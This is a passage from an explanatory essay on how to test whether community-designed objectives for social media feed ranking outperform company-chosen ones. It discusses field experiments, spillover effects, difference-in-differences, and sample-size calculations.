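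These field experiments show that objectives matter, but no community chose the objectives, so they don't show that communities choose good ones. Different feeds improved different things, which makes the choice worth arguing over. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes another experiment, in which a bridging feed sometimes brought liberals and conservatives closer together, while a feed designed for "intelligence" made their factual judgements more accurate. Experiments can show what each feed does, but somebody still has to decide whether agreement or accuracy matters more.

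### What short experiments miss

Fewer than 7,000 people saw the Challenge's new feeds, so politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently for them. If a whole platform rewarded constructive posts, many creators would adapt. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits, but creators might instead learn to sound constructive without being so, an example of Goodhart's law. Both would probably happen, and the balance would depend on how easily people could fake the qualities that the classifier rewards.

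Experiments also provide little information about people who leave. Of the 17,095 people who installed the Challenge's extension, 3,739 answered the final survey. People left all the groups at similar rates, so this shouldn't have biased the comparison much, but the results describe the kind of people who stay. A platform also needs to know whether a new feed gradually drives users away. In Facebook's test of its quality terms, this took up to two years to become clear.

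An old objective can also keep affecting people after the platform has dropped it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. This seems to be partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appear in the chronological feed. Someone who tested only the switch away from the algorithm might conclude that it had no political influence. A community that replaces an engagement-based objective may similarly see little improvement at first, because its members still follow the accounts that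 the old one recommended.

Effects on a whole community are the hardest to detect, because an ordinary A/B test can get even their direction wrong. In the invented town, each resident who reads council posts loses 3 points but gives all 1,000 residents 0.01 points each. Suppose nobody reads the posts until the platform puts them in the feeds of 500 randomly chosen residents. Everyone gains 500 × 0.01 = 5 points, but the readers also lose 3, so they end up 2 points better off and the others 5. Comparing the two groups, the company concludes that the new feed makes its users 3 points worse off and drops it, although giving it to everyone would have made every resident 10 − 3 = 7 points better off.

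### Comparing users with non-users

If a platform changes everyone's feed at once, no users are left for a control group. Researchers can instead measure users and non-users before and after the change. Suppose average well-being among users rises from 60 to 63 on a 100-point scale, while among non-users it rises from 62 to 64. Something other than the feed, such as a mild winter, has probably helped both groups, so the researchers subtract the non-users' gain:

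estimated effect = (63 − 60) − (64 − 62) = 1 point

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups' well-being would have changed by the same amount without the new feed, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but something else could still have affected one group at the same time, such as exams if most users are students.

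People who switch groups can also distort the result. Suppose 20 of 100 users have a well-being score of 40 and the other 80 have a score of 65, for an average of 60. If those 20 quit, the average among the remaining users rises to 65 although nobody feels any better. Researchers should therefore keep everyone in the group they belonged to before the change. If the new feed improves the council, non-users also benefit, so subtracting their gain from users' gain understates the feed's benefit.

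The Challenge used the same subtraction, but compared users with new feeds to users whose feeds stayed the same. It assigned users to the groups at random, so the assumption of equal trends was much safer.

### A fair test of a community's objective

To find out whether communities choose better objectives than companies, researchers would have to compare objectives chosen by each, which the food charity's study didn't do. In a fair test, a company team and a group of residents would have the same budget, data and help from engineers. Otherwise one feed might do better only because it was better engineered.

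Whole towns should get one feed or the other, so that the test can detect effects on local government and on people who don't use the platform. Each town in the community group should design its own objective. Testing one jointly designed feed in a hundred towns would show only whether that group of designers had chosen well, and another group might do worse.

People may like a feed more because they know their neighbours designed it. Researchers could measure this by telling a random half of the towns who had designed their feed and telling the others only after the test. The design groups would know either way, so researchers should analyse their answers separately.

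The choice of outcomes could decide which feed wins the test. The company's feed would probably do best on time spent, and the community's feed on whatever the community set out to improve. Both sides should therefore name their outcomes before the test starts, and an independent group should add some that neither feed optimises for, such as how many people can name a decision the council is about to make.

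The test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about this many answers in each:

answers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 1,568 answers per group, and detecting a difference of 0.03, about the size of the Challenge's effect on polarisation, takes about 17,400. People in the same town also tend to give similar answers, so each answer adds less information. If researchers survey 200 people per town and 2% of the variation in answers is between towns, they need 1 + (199 × 0.02) = 4.98 times as many answers. They would then need about 40 towns per group to detect the larger difference and about 430 to detect the smaller one. Surveying the same people beforehand would reduce these numbers. But two redesigned feeds may differ from each other by less than either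 differs from the current one, so the difference between them could easily be smaller than 0.03.

Outside researchers would struggle to do this with browser extensions, which worked only on desktop computers in these experiments. The experiments are also expensive. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's call for entries, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), estimated that recruiting and paying participants would cost about $50,000 per feed, and the team ended up spending over $400,000 on recruitment. A platform could change the feed for a whole town at little cost. It would need to promise to keep the change for a year or more even if revenue fell, because Cheng and colleagues observe that a design change is unlikely to last if it loses too many advertising views.

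Researchers could run a smaller version on Bluesky without a company's permission to change its main feed. Members of the Challenge's team are building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools that will let people create and use customised feeds there. Researchers could ask several existing communities to design objectives, then randomly assign volunteers from each to either their community's feed or a professionally designed one. This would test whether people prefer what their own community chose. It probably couldn't show whether a town became less hostile or better informed, because too few of its residents would use the feed.
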